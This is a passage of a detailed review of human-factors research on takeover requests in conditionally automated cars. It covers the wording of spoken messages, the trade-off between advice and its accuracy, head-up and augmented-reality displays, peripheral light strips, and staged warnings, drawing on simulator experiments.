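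A stopped vehicle falls between these cases. At 361 metres, ten seconds away, a car 1.8 metres wide takes up about 0.3 degrees of the driver's view, a little over half the width of the full moon. Its image grows by only about a tenth in the next second, so the driver can see a car but can't easily tell that it is standing still. "Stopped" is therefore the most useful word in the message. Two seconds away, the image grows by half or more each second, so the driver no longer needs the word.

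### Telling the driver where to look

The request needs little detail about the location of a broken-down vehicle in the driver's own lane, because the driver will look ahead anyway. Drivers are less likely to check the traffic behind and alongside them. Most drivers in Gold's study did not look over their shoulder even when they had seven seconds to take over. In the hearing-loss experiment, the picture that gave the smoothest takeovers showed a car approaching from behind.

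Speech is a slow way to give a location, and a spoken "left" is as ambiguous as a buzz on the left side of the seat. A spoken warning has to name the hazard as well as the side, so "car on the left" is safer than "left". A picture of the driver's car with another car beside it also avoids the ambiguity. Some displays can also attach graphics to the hazard itself.

### Advice that may be wrong

If the car advises a lane change, the driver doesn't have to choose between braking and steering. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research in which displays that analysed the situation or suggested a decision led to more successful manoeuvres than displays that only added information. But the advice has to be easy to understand. In the hearing-loss experiment, drivers who got the advice through seat vibration alone took 2.9 seconds to start steering, the slowest of the combinations.

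The greater danger is bad advice. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied when people follow a car's suggestions. They first asked 315 people to rate outcomes from −10 to +10. These are the averages for a possible collision at a junction:

| | Avoiding is right | Carrying on is right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | +5.57 | +0.25 |
| Driver carries on | −3.96 | +2.77 |

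Suppose the car's advice is right with probability *p*. When the car advises carrying on, a driver who obeys scores 2.77*p* − 3.96(1 − *p*) on average, and one who avoids anyway scores 0.25*p* + 5.57(1 − *p*). Obeying is better only if *p* is above 0.79. When the car advises avoiding, obeying is better whenever *p* is above 0.21. By these ratings, an all-clear must be much more accurate than a warning before people should follow it. "Move to the left lane" needs the higher accuracy because it implies that the left lane is clear. On a motorway, an all-clear must be right much more than 79% of the time, because a collision there is far worse than −3.96 points implies.

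People in a hurry do not weigh advice in this way. In the next experiments, participants sat at a desktop simulator and pressed keys to accept or reject spoken suggestions about avoiding a collision, overtaking or choosing a route. With no time limit, 54 people took 3.5 seconds on average, and their choices scored 15% below the best possible. Another 54 people were told that the car was 90% accurate and had a fixed time to decide:

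| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best possible score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 49% |
| 1.5 s | 38% |
| 2.5 s | 24% |

With less time, people followed the car more often in the collision task and defaulted to the cautious choice in the other two. The researchers had paired each correct outcome with an incorrect one, so simply obeying the car was often wrong. One participant explained, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear."

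The scene froze while people decided, and they never saw the consequences, so these percentages do not predict crashes. But the finding that hurried people stop judging the advice plausibly holds on a real road, where the driver also has to find the pedals. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading alerts slowed drivers' search for hazards and made them more likely to miss things in plain view.

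Advice can also go out of date before the driver acts on it. Suppose the left lane is clear when the voice starts, and the driver enters it six seconds later. In that time, a car approaching at 200 km/h, which is legal on parts of the German motorway network, gains 117 metres on one travelling at 130 km/h. To give sound advice, the automated car would need to detect vehicles further behind than that, and it would have to withdraw the advice if the gap closed.

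A car with such good sensors could often change lanes by itself, as faster Level 3 systems must already be able to do during a minimum risk manoeuvre. Drivers therefore have the least need for advice in the cars that can give it most reliably. For other cars, "Check left" is better than "Move left". If the advice is wrong, a driver told to check left glances there unnecessarily, but a driver told to move left may hit someone if they obey without looking.

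### Showing how sure the car is

Some designers try to prevent blind trust by displaying the car's confidence, either as a general figure, such as a bar that shrinks as the car becomes less certain, or as a specific statement, such as "Lane markings unclear". Mehrotra and colleagues found studies in which confidence displays improved drivers' situation awareness and their response to alerts. But they recommend information about outside objects and particular limits over general confidence, citing work in which specific information gave better results. Only two of the 96 designs they reviewed followed this recommendation, so there is little evidence for it.

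There are still good reasons to agree with it. "Lane markings unclear" directs the driver's attention to the road surface, while "80% confident" gives no hint of where to look. A single accuracy figure also combines false alarms with missed hazards, which should affect the driver's choice very differently, as the calculation above shows.

People respond to stated accuracy when they have time. With no time limit, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study followed suggestions much more often from a car that announced 90% accuracy than from one that announced 60%. The researchers report no similarly clear increase from 90% to 99%, although the number of wrong suggestions falls tenfold. A maker that improves its system from 90% to 99% would therefore gain little from announcing the new figure to the driver.

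A display of uncertainty is most useful before a request, as a hint that one may be coming. During the request, the word "possible" can be enough. "Possible obstacle ahead" prompts the driver to look before braking and takes less than a second longer to say. The car should say "possible" only when it is uncertain, or drivers will learn to ignore the word.

### Wording and voice

Urgent wording helps up to a point. Mehrotra and colleagues report that messages that included timing, such as "takeover soon" and "takeover now", led to better driving than less urgent ones. Designers can reserve "now" for requests that need immediate action.

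The choice of voice seems to matter less. Wang, Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Speech-based takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, tested synthetic male and female voices and the voice of each driver's partner on 18 people, with lead times of 5 and 12 seconds. At 5 seconds, the male voice led to sharper sideways acceleration than the others. Most drivers preferred the synthetic female voice and disliked hearing their partner. With so few people and several measures, the result for the male voice needs repeating before a carmaker acts on it.

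Style may have a larger effect. In a simulator study of 49 people, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity May Be Safer*, found that drivers turned their attention to the road sooner and drove more steadily when the voice matched their own tendency to be dominant or submissive. A car would have to learn the driver's personality to use this, so a neutral, clear voice is a sensible default.

### The AAA Foundation's recommendations

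Mehrotra and colleagues drew ten recommendations from their review for the AAA Foundation. The review covers papers up to April 2021, so later experiments can partly test the recommendations.

| Recommendation | What later evidence adds |
|---|---|
| Use several senses | Supported. In the *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* experiment, drivers started steering after 2.1 s with symbol and vibration, and 2.5 to 2.6 s with either alone. |
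| Use visual displays for status and detail, with pictures before text | Partly supported. The same experiment found no clear delay when a symbol alone carried advice or place. |
| Use sound or touch to regain attention | Supported for sound. Takeovers failed less often when a voice joined the pop-up and vibration in the 2025 experiment with a television series. |
| Show system status clearly and continuously | Not tested in the later experiments covered here. |
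| Point to the danger or describe the traffic | Mixed. A picture of nearby traffic, with vibration, made driving smoother but reactions slower. |
| Give the reason or the system's limits | Not tested directly since. The older result from Forster and colleagues agrees. |
| Support the driver's decision and show the required action | Contradicted in part. Advice by vibration alone was slow, and Zhang and colleagues found that hurried people stop judging advice. |
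| Allow enough time | Supported. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve with time up to a point. |
| Match the signal's strength to the urgency | Weakly supported. Eight people in a trial by Zhang and colleagues chose better when beeps came only in difficult cases than when they came every time. |
| Use stages | Required by Regulation 157, which is a legal rule and not new evidence. |

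The list is a reasonable starting point, but some of its items have stronger support than others. Mehrotra and colleagues could add a suggestion to their working list after a single mention in one paper. They also likened the share of designs that followed a principle to the strength of its evidence, but that share mostly measures how common a design is. They did not pool results across studies, and they call for a meta-analysis to do so.

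The recommendation on required actions needs the most care. Showing the driver what to look for has reasonable support, but recommending a particular manoeuvre is safe only if the car can confirm that the lane it is sending the driver into is safe to enter.

### Three messages for the reading driver

The following messages would come straight after the chime and the first seat pulses. The times include a quarter of a second for each pause between sentences.

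| Message | Speaking time | Left of a 5-second budget | Left of a 20-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over." | 0.8 s | 4.2 s | 19.2 s |
| "Take over. Stopped vehicle ahead." | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 17.5 s |
| "Take over. Stopped vehicle in your lane. Move to the left lane." | 4.3 s | 0.7 s | 15.7 s |

When drivers have five seconds to take over, the evidence favours saying only "Take over." In Gold's experiment, drivers given five seconds first braked after 2.1 seconds on average. By then, the voice in the longest message would only just have finished saying "stopped vehicle", so most drivers would have acted before hearing the advice. A symbol can show the reason and the position of nearby traffic, since drivers in the hearing-loss experiment drove more smoothly with such a picture and lost only a fraction of a second. The car could also display the reason and advice a little later than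 the command, as tested in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*.

When the driver has 20 seconds to take over, the command with the reason is the better choice. It resembles the sentence that got Forster's participants to put their magazines down sooner, and the driver can hear all of it and still have more than 17 seconds left. "Please take over soon" would suit the situation better than "Take over" and adds only half a second. Translation can add more, so a maker should time the message in every language it offers. The car would also need to know about the stopped vehicle while it is still 722 metres away, probably from other vehicles or roadside equipment.

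The driver in the running example has ten seconds, which neither experiment tested. The message "Take over. Stopped vehicle ahead." is a reasonable compromise because the command comes first, so a driver who is ready can act without waiting for the rest.

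## Choosing the display and the point of view

The driver who is reading hears "Take over. Stopped vehicle ahead." while the seat pulses. A picture can add what would take too long to say, such as the position of a car approaching on the right. The designer has to decide where in the cabin to put the picture, and whether to show the scene from the driver's point of view or from above.

### What a glance costs

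To look from one place to another, the eyes have to turn, which takes about a tenth of a second for a large jump, and refocus, which takes several tenths. Opticians measure focus in dioptres, or one divided by the distance in metres. Focusing on a book half a metre away takes 2 dioptres, and focusing on a road hundreds of metres away takes almost none.

| Place | Angle from the road ahead | Refocusing to look back at the road | Clutter and occlusion |
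|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument panel | About 18° down | 1.3 dioptres | Hides no road, but shares space with the speed and other symbols |
| Centre screen | About 35° down and sideways | 1.1 dioptres | Hides no road, but competes with maps and music |
| Phone or tablet in the hands | About 45° down | 2 dioptres | Interrupts the side task, but keeps the eyes on the device |
| Lights at the edge of vision | None | None | Can reflect in the windscreen at night |
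| Head-up display | About 5° down | 0.4 dioptres | Can cover the road just ahead |
| Augmented-reality display | None, once the driver looks at the hazard | 0.1 dioptres or less | Can cover the hazard itself |

A head-up display reflects an image off the windscreen so that it seems to float ahead of the car. An augmented-reality display does the same but makes its graphics appear attached to real objects. Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025), in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, put the image 2.5 metres from the eyes for an ordinary head-up display and more than 10 metres away for an augmented-reality display. The other distances and the angles in the table are estimates for an ordinary car. Eyes tolerate a focusing error of about 0.3 dioptres before an image looks blurred, so a driver can read an augmented-reality display while focused on the road. An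 ordinary head-up display falls just outside that tolerance.

Simulator experiments probably understate this advantage, because most simulators show the road on screens a metre or two away and the experiments tend to recruit young people, whose eyes refocus easily. A driver of 60 may need glasses to read a book, and will then see the road as a blur until they take the glasses off, wherever the display is.

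### Screens below the windscreen

Most experiments put the takeover symbol on the instrument panel, where drivers expect to find warnings, but looking there can take their eyes off the road. *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers' takeover performance* (Shi, Chai and colleagues, 2024) cites one eye-tracking study in which drivers looked at the panel in preference to the road during a takeover, and another in which they looked at it longest just before deciding what to do, when they most needed to see the traffic.

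A takeover request is less effective on a screen further from the road. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025), 29 people typed or did a visual search task in a simulated car. The request appeared either in the driver's line of sight, as on a head-up display, or on a tablet mounted 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. Drivers took over by pressing a button on the wheel. They responded about 0.6 seconds later to the tablet when the analysis included missed takeovers. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 22 metres in that time.

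Regulation 157 requires a signal close to the driver's line of sight, so the centre screen can repeat the message but should not show information that appears nowhere else.

Kim and colleagues' review found that showing the request on the driver's own phone did not affect takeover time, even though a driver using the phone is already looking at it. A phone can also lose its connection to the car, and a message there doesn't help a driver who is reading a book. If a carmaker does use the phone, the best message is probably the words "Look up" on an otherwise blank screen, because any detail gives the driver a reason to keep looking down.

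### Lights at the edge of vision

Sharp central vision covers only about 5 degrees. Outside it, the eye is still good at detecting motion and changes of light, so a driver can notice a light there without looking at it.

Shi and colleagues compared three places for the visual part of a request: the instrument panel, a head-up display, and light strips along the left, right and bottom of the driver's view. Thirty students aged 19 to 23 played Tetris on a phone while the car drove at 90 km/h in the middle lane of three. Seven seconds before reaching a broken-down vehicle, the car beeped and showed the request. Half of the students got a plain red warning. The others got a warning that also marked each neighbouring lane as safe (green) or unsafe (red), and red on both sides meant they should brake.

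| | Instrument panel | Head-up display | Light strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.69 s | 2.67 s | 2.45 s |
| Time looking at the request | 0.33 s | 0.53 s | 0.03 s |
| Time looking at the broken-down vehicle | 1.52 s | 1.17 s | 1.41 s |
| Time looking at the rest of the road | 4.5 s | 4.5 s | 4.8 s |

The looking times are calculated from the researchers' percentages of the seven seconds. Drivers hardly looked at the light strips, yet those who got the lane colours took over sooner with the strips than with either of the other displays. With the plain warning, all three display positions worked equally well, presumably because the beeps had already given drivers all the information a red light could. The display's position also made no difference to how sharply people braked and steered.

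The content mattered more for takeover quality. Drivers who saw lane colours had an average peak acceleration of 4.5 m/s², against 5.7 for those who saw the plain warning. But the drivers with lane colours also spent less time looking in the mirrors, 0.5 seconds instead of 0.9. Checking the mirrors less is harmless when the colours are right, as they always were in this experiment.

Light strips have limits that a study of 30 students who had just learned the code would not reveal. About one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green, and a strip that uses only colour gives him no other clue. Someone looking down at a book may barely see a light at the base of the windscreen, so the strip should run along the doors as well. Bright sunlight may also wash it out. Moving lights are another option, but the evidence for them is unsettled. Kim and colleagues reported that drivers in Borojeni's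 experiment steered sooner when the light moved, whereas Shi and colleagues describe the same experiment as finding no noticeable difference.

### Head-up displays and the attention tunnel

The head-up display did no better than the instrument panel in that experiment, although it sits much closer to the road. Drivers looked at it for longer and spent less time looking at the broken-down vehicle. Shi and colleagues call this an "attention tunnel", in which a graphic holds the driver's attention even though the hazard is visible just beyond it. The measurement may exaggerate the effect, because a driver who seems to be looking at a head-up symbol may be looking through it at the road.

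Researchers who study pilots and drivers also use the term inattentional blindness for failing to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) reviews the evidence on this problem with head-up displays in cars. Large or prominent graphics can make it harder to see what is behind them, but nobody yet knows how much prominence is too much. In two experiments, boxes fitted around a hazard, such as a pedestrian or a braking car, made drivers less likely to miss it.

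This suggests that where a graphic points matters as much as how big it is. *The Effects of Augmented Reality Head-Up Display Graphics on Driver Situation Awareness* (Greatbatch, Kim and Doerzaph, 2023) distinguishes screen-relative graphics, which stay at a fixed spot on the windscreen, from world-relative ones, which are attached to something outside the car. A well-placed world-relative graphic draws the driver's eyes to the hazard, while a screen-relative one draws them to the graphic itself.

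### Do overlays speed the reaction or improve the choice?

The most useful experiment on this question is *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Stanton and colleagues, 2019). In it, 25 people, with an average age of 26, played Angry Birds on a tablet while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h. The car requested a takeover 12 seconds before it would have reached a slow vehicle, as a group of cars approached in the left lane at 150 km/h. Sometimes the group was about 165 metres behind, which left almost 15 seconds to change lanes safely. At other times it was only 50 metres behind, so the driver had to brake and let the cars pass.

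Every request used seat vibration. On three of the four drives, the researchers added graphics to the simulated road: a blue sphere around the slow vehicle, a "carpet" that marked the left lane green when it was free and put a red barrier along it when it was not, or an arrow that showed whether to change lanes or brake.

| Display | First steering movement, lane free | Lane change done, lane free | Right choice, lane free | Needless braking, lane free | Right choice, lane occupied |
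|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 2.0 s | 7.0 s | 96% | 12% | 77% |
| Sphere | 2.3 s | 6.7 s | 87% | 33% | 79% |
| Carpet | 2.1 s | 5.5 s | 100% | 3% | 85% |
| Arrow | 2.1 s | 5.5 s | 100% | 7% | 84% |

Drivers looked up and moved the wheel at about the same time whatever the display. Eriksson and colleagues had expected this, since grabbing the wheel takes little thought. Kim and colleagues' review also found that augmented reality did not affect takeover time. But drivers with the carpet or arrow overlay finished changing lanes about 1.4 seconds sooner, because they spent less time deciding.

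The evidence that overlays prevent dangerous choices is weaker. When the left lane was occupied, 58 of 75 takeovers went well with vibration alone and 64 of 75 with the carpet, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even when shown a red barrier or a red arrow, about 15% of drivers pulled out before the approaching cars had passed.

The sphere marked the hazard accurately, but a third of drivers braked even though the next lane was free, nearly three times as many as with vibration alone. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people either did not understand the sphere or took it as a sign of danger. Drivers could already see the slow vehicle clearly, so marking it added little. They needed to know whether they could change lanes. A sphere might work better for a hazard that is hard to see, such as a stationary car 361 metres away.

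### Showing everything at once or step by step

A richer overlay can combine the request, its reason and the advice. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* reports a 2026 experiment on whether to show them together. Twenty-one people aged 20 to 30 watched recorded city drives on a 24-inch monitor while a camera tracked their eyes. In each drive, the request appeared when a broken-down vehicle or roadworks was seven seconds ahead.

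One version showed everything immediately. The step-by-step version began with "Please take over" and a warning icon. After 1.5 seconds it added the reason and marked the hazard, and after 3 seconds it added a recommended manoeuvre and a line along the suggested path. The researchers also compared still graphics with moving ones, in which icons pulsed and the path line flowed.

| | All at once | Step by step |
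|---|---|---|
| First look at the information, still graphics | 1.48 s | 0.28 s |
| First look at the information, moving graphics | 0.93 s | 0.92 s |
| Number of times the eyes settled on it | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Usability rating out of 100 | 70 | 78 |

With still graphics, viewers also understood the car's intentions better when the information came in steps. Overall, viewers did not look at the moving graphics any sooner than the still ones, and they looked at them longer each time. The simplest explanation is that a still icon is easy to find on its own but not among several messages.

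The participants in this experiment did not take over a car. They were told to watch, so their eyes were already on the screen when the request appeared, and the 0.28 seconds before their first look does not apply to someone reading a book. They may also have looked at the step-by-step version less often partly because it showed less. The researchers left the path line out of their measurements of where people looked, so the results don't show how much attention the line took from the road.

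A video also cannot test whether the steps appear in time for the driver to use them. Drivers in Gold's study, who also had seven seconds, first braked after 3.1 seconds and steered after 3.7 on average. Advice that appears after 3 seconds would therefore reach the average driver just as they start to act, and quicker drivers after they had chosen. Showing information in steps is worth testing in a real takeover task, but the first step should include whatever the driver needs to choose.

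### Eye movements before the request

Another experiment, *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), used eye tracking to study drivers during the five seconds before a takeover request. The visual characteristics it measured were pupil size, how long the eyes rested on one spot, and how long they took to jump to the next.

Participants rode in a simulator at 100 km/h while either watching videos and answering questions or reading news and sending messages. A fixed tablet showed the takeover request with a tone, either five seconds before a motorway exit or on an ordinary stretch of road with nothing ahead. Drivers responded by pressing a button. Only 27 of the 42 people recruited produced usable data.

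People who scored higher on a combination of the three eye measurements pressed the button sooner. A machine-learning model predicted the speed category correctly 82% of the time from this score, the driver's age, gender and experience, the side task and the situation. The score contributed 29% to the predictions, more than any other factor.

The 82% accuracy is based on about 22 test trials. The model got 18 right, and the next best model got 16. Each person contributed four trials, and the researchers split the trials at random into training and test sets, so the model had probably trained on other trials from the same people. The score also relies on the assumption that a larger pupil means less awareness of the road, but pupils also widen in dim light.

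The experiment by Wan and colleagues supports the idea that eye movements before a takeover request can help predict how quickly the driver will respond. A carmaker could use this information to adapt the request to the driver's state. Wan and colleagues describe their finding as predictive, not causal, and they measured only the button press. Every driver saw the same display, so the experiment cannot show which display is best.

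### The view from the seat and the view from above

A first-person display draws the conflict as seen from the driver's seat, for example with a marker on the stopped vehicle. A bird's-eye display shows the car and the vehicles around it from above. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, a study of how people learn to read sonar plots, sums up older research on aircraft displays. In that research, pilots did better during final descent with a display drawn from their own perspective. Views from outside still had some advantages when the aim was to understand a space rather than move through it.

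By analogy, a first-person display should help the driver find a hazard ahead, because the marker appears where the hazard is and the driver doesn't have to translate from one picture to another. A bird's-eye display should help the driver know whether the next lane is free, because much of the traffic they need to check is behind them. A windscreen graphic can't be attached to a car approaching on the right from 50 metres back.

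A first-person display can still show a conclusion about the next lane, as the green carpet did. But a carpet shows only the car's conclusion, whereas a bird's-eye picture shows the vehicles that conclusion depends on. A driver who glances in the mirror can check the picture against what they see and notice if a vehicle is missing.

A view from above that shows both the stopped vehicle 361 metres ahead and a fast car 117 metres behind must cover 478 metres of road. Drawn to scale on a display 12 centimetres tall, a car 4.5 metres long would be about a millimetre long. The designer can shorten the range, which leaves out the stopped vehicle, or give up scale and draw each of the three lanes as a block that is either empty or occupied. The blocks are easier to read at a glance. The direction of travel should always be at the top, so that left on the display is left on the road.

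Few experiments test this directly, and none covered here displayed the same conflict from both points of view and then had drivers take over a car. The closest is by Zhou and colleagues, who compared three head-up designs. One showed simple lane lines with the driver's car. Another showed a moving miniature scene of the car, several lanes and other road users, seen from outside the car. The third attached lane lines and markers to the real road, as seen from the driver's seat. Eighteen young drivers watched eight-second clips on a monitor, pressed a key when they thought they should take over, and then answered questions about the scene.

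Drivers with the first-person overlay answered 75% to 94% of the questions correctly. In the most complex scenes, drivers answered about 84% correctly with the overlay, 64% with the simple lane lines and 24% with the miniature scene. In scenes of medium complexity, they took 1.7 seconds to react with the miniature scene and 0.8 seconds with the overlay. The researchers suggest that drivers had trouble judging other vehicles' speeds in the miniature scene.

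This experiment's evidence that the outside view is worse is weaker than it looks. Only six people saw each combination of display and scene, and each person saw each display at a different level of complexity. The clips also came from dashboard cameras and showed only what was ahead, so they could not test the outside view's main advantage, which is showing traffic behind and beside the car.

Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment by Werneke and colleagues in which drivers rated a bird's-eye display more highly than a late warning that marked a dangerous vehicle with a sphere. These ratings are opinions, and the displays also differed in timing.

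The relevant virtual-reality experiments compare types of display, not points of view. Colley and Rukzio (2021) showed 20 people critical situations in virtual reality, using augmented reality, a head-up display or bands of light. The participants found all the concepts reasonable and trusted the car more with them, but they were passengers and did not have to drive. *Exploring the use of augmented reality interfaces* (2019) used mixed reality, which combines real and simulated elements, to compare an augmented-reality windscreen with a screen below it when drivers had to take over at short notice in a city. The open-access project *Westdrive X LoopAR* offers a virtual-reality setting for comparing ways of interacting with drivers during takeover requests, so another laboratory could use it to compare points of view without building a simulator.

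*Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) evaluates a bird's-eye view in the field for people who steer full-scale vehicles remotely. A view that helps remote drivers may add less for someone in the car, who has a windscreen and mirrors.

### Leaving the picture on

A traffic picture could stay on the display throughout the drive, so that the driver has already seen it when a takeover request comes. The evidence on a related display is discouraging for emergencies. Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, tested 50 people in a moving simulator. Their car followed ten metres behind another at 80 km/h, with the two linked electronically. A display showed the gap in metres and whether the link was working.

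Without the display, people intervened about 80% more often while the link was working. When the car ahead braked, the display did not significantly change how soon people braked. They crashed in about 39% of trials with the display and 22% without it. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the display made them safer. Continuous information can evidently stop drivers from taking over needlessly, but it may also lead them not to act when they should.

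### When the overlay is wrong or missing

Augmented reality works only if the graphics land on the right object, and small errors grow with distance. The display may point too far to one side, for example by 1 degree. The driver's head can also easily move 5 centimetres sideways when putting a book down. If the car does not track the eyes to correct for this movement, the graphic shifts by *h*(*D* − *d*) / *d*, where *h* is the head movement, *D* the distance to the object and *d* the distance to the display's image.

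| Distance to the object | Sideways error, display 1° off | Head moves 5 cm, image at 10 m | Head moves 5 cm, image at 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.6 m |
| 100 m | 1.7 m | 0.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 361 m | 6.3 m | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

A motorway lane is about 3.75 metres wide, so at 361 metres an error of 1 degree puts the marker for the stopped vehicle more than a lane away. The driver may then wrongly think the middle lane is clear, or swerve into the blocked lane. An ordinary head-up display with its image at 2.5 metres should not show such markers.

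Braking also moves the image, because it makes the car's nose dip. If the nose dips by half a degree and the display does not correct for this, a driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the road will see a mark meant for 100 metres ahead at only 58 metres.

A graphic can hide what it marks even when it is perfectly aligned. At 361 metres, a symbol 1 degree wide and centred on the stopped vehicle would cover the vehicle, the rest of its lane and about a third of the lane on either side. A thin pointer above the vehicle is safer than a filled shape. A carpet should cover only about the first 50 metres of the lane, where an error of 1 degree shifts it by less than a metre.

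A well-aligned overlay can still be wrong about the traffic. Eriksson and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice without checking it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no advice appeared. Their graphics were always right, so they could not measure either kind of error, but their results give a rough idea of how much error is tolerable. When the left lane was occupied, 23% of drivers pulled out too early with vibration alone and 15% with a correct carpet. If every driver followed a false green carpet, the carpet would do more harm than good once it was wrong in more than about 9% of such cases. A carmaker should aim for an error rate many times lower.

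Drivers will probably follow a carpet display more often than not, even when its guidance is wrong. In Eriksson's study, drivers turned their heads less after the takeover request when they had the arrow than when they had vibration alone. The students in Shi's study looked in the mirrors less when they had lane colours.

Missing graphics are harder to notice than wrong ones. If the car marks the vehicle on the right but fails to detect a motorcycle on the left, the driver may assume the unmarked lane is clear. A third colour, such as grey, for "not known" would help, although drivers would have to learn it. If the car requests a takeover because spray has obscured a camera, its overlays may depend on that camera, so the car should switch them off and show only the request and its reason.

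### A display for the reading driver

In the running example, the stopped vehicle is in the middle lane, another car is approaching on the right, and the automated car detects nothing in the left lane.

| Element | Where | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Light strips | Doors and base of the windscreen | Red and pulsing on the right, steady white on the left |
| Hands and wheel, with "Stopped vehicle ahead" | Head-up display, just below the road | The request and its reason |
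| Thin pointer | Augmented-reality display, above the stopped vehicle | Where to look |
| Three lane blocks, direction of travel at the top | Beside the hands-and-wheel symbol | Obstacle in the middle lane, car on the right, nothing detected on the left |

All of these should appear with the chime, because a driver who looks up from a book after a second or two needs to see the lane blocks before choosing what to do. The pictures stay still and only the lights pulse, because movement helps at the edge of vision but brought no benefit in the recorded-video experiment. The pulsing also shows which side is occupied to a driver who cannot tell the colours apart.

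The left side has no green light or carpet. Green means that the lane is safe, and the car cannot guarantee that for the six seconds or so that the driver may need. With white and an empty block, the driver still has a reason to check the mirror. Drivers will probably lose some of the speed they gained from green signals in both Shi's and Eriksson's experiments, but no one has tested how much.

As soon as the driver starts to change lanes, the car should remove the pointer and the blocks, much as Eriksson's simulator hid its overlays when the car crossed into the next lane. A cheaper car can leave out the pointer and show the lane blocks on the instrument panel. It is better to keep the light strips, because drivers responded to them sooner than to a head-up display and hardly had to look away from the road.

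## Giving the request in stages

The driver in the running example has ten seconds, so the car has to send every signal at once. If the car detects a limit earlier, it can give a quiet notice first, then a prompt to look at the road, and then the takeover request.

A single request makes the driver do everything at once, and drivers tend to take over before they understand the traffic around them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, cite earlier measurements of this. In a review of 25 studies, drivers took over after about three seconds on average. In a laboratory test, people needed at least seven seconds of video to reproduce the basic layout of a traffic scene, and their estimates of other vehicles' speeds were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Truck drivers using a tablet needed about 4.6 seconds to get their hands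 and feet ready.

| Stage | Example | What it should restore | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | "Exit in one minute." | Attention, by loosening the hold of the side task | Nothing yet |
| Prompt to look | "Please watch the road." | Situation awareness | Looks up while the car keeps driving |
| Takeover request | "Take over." | Hands on the wheel, feet at the pedals | Drives |

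### Three stages at a motorway exit

Tan and Zhang (2026), in *When there is no rush to take over*, tested a sequence like this in a simulator at Pennsylvania State University. Thirty-two people took over at motorway exits after either a single request or a request in three stages (information, warning and command). The stages used speech, moving graphics or both. When the request came in stages, drivers looked at the road sooner, spent less time preparing and took over sooner. They also trusted the system more and reported less mental workload.

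A faster takeover matters little at an exit the car has known about since the trip began. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023) gives a better reason for using stages. Earlier research had recommended requests up to 60 seconds ahead, but with that much time drivers find it hard to judge the urgency. The 32 participants each took over at 12 exits, and as a group they used eight strategies for dividing their attention. Stages made them less likely to switch back and forth between the side task and the road. A staged request tells the driver when it is still fine to read and when to stop. The two papers probably describe the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

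The stages most helped women and people who did not respond until the command. The benefit for late responders matters more to a designer, because they have the least time left. The study had only 32 participants, so the difference between men and women needs to be replicated. Participants in the 2023 paper also had 12 exits in which to learn what the stages meant, but someone in a rented car would not.

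### Asking the driver only to watch

At some places on a route, trouble is likely but not certain. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested a monitoring request for such places, which asks the driver to watch the road but not to take over. The request needs only a map and the car's position, so the car can give it long before its sensors could detect a hazard.

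Forty-one people played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while a simulated car drove through a city at 50 km/h. The results cover 38 of them. The car passed five zebra crossings on each drive, and at two of them pedestrians stepped out from behind a truck or bus stop. On one drive, a gong and the words "Please monitor" came 12 seconds before every crossing. If pedestrians appeared, a takeover request followed five seconds before the crossing. On another drive, drivers got only the takeover request.

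| | Monitoring request first | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.9 s after the monitoring request | 1.8 s after the takeover request |
| Hand on the wheel | 0.4 s before the takeover request | 2.6 s after it |
| First braking | 1.9 s after the takeover request | 2.3 s after it |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 21 | 27 |

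Drivers braked 0.44 seconds sooner after a monitoring request. A car travels about six metres in that time at 50 km/h. They braked about equally hard on both drives. Thirty-one of the 38 drivers preferred the system with monitoring requests.

Some of the gain must come from the extra seven seconds of notice. A single takeover request 12 seconds ahead might have worked as well at the two crossings with pedestrians, but it would also have made people take over at the three empty ones. After a monitoring request, drivers braked at an empty crossing in only 1 of 114 cases. The main advantage of the monitoring request is that the car can warn early without handing over control unnecessarily.

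During a monitoring request, the driver has the same duty as at Level 2, so a carmaker that uses these requests at Level 3 has to decide what the car does if the driver keeps playing.

### How long to leave between two warnings

If the second warning follows too soon, the driver has not had time to prepare, and if it comes too late, their attention may have drifted back to the side task. Zhang and colleagues tested intervals of 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds on 32 people playing Tetris on a phone. A simulated car drove at 100 km/h towards hazards such as a broken-down truck. A voice said "attention please" and, after the interval, "take over please". The second message always came seven seconds before the hazard.

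| Interval between messages | 3 s | 5 s | 7 s | 9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel, relative to the second message | 0.3 s after | 1.4 s before | 2.6 s before | 3.6 s before |
| Takeover time after the second message | 1.52 s | 1.15 s | 1.25 s | 1.52 s |
| Peak acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Drivers' opinion of the interval | Too short | About right | About right | Too long |

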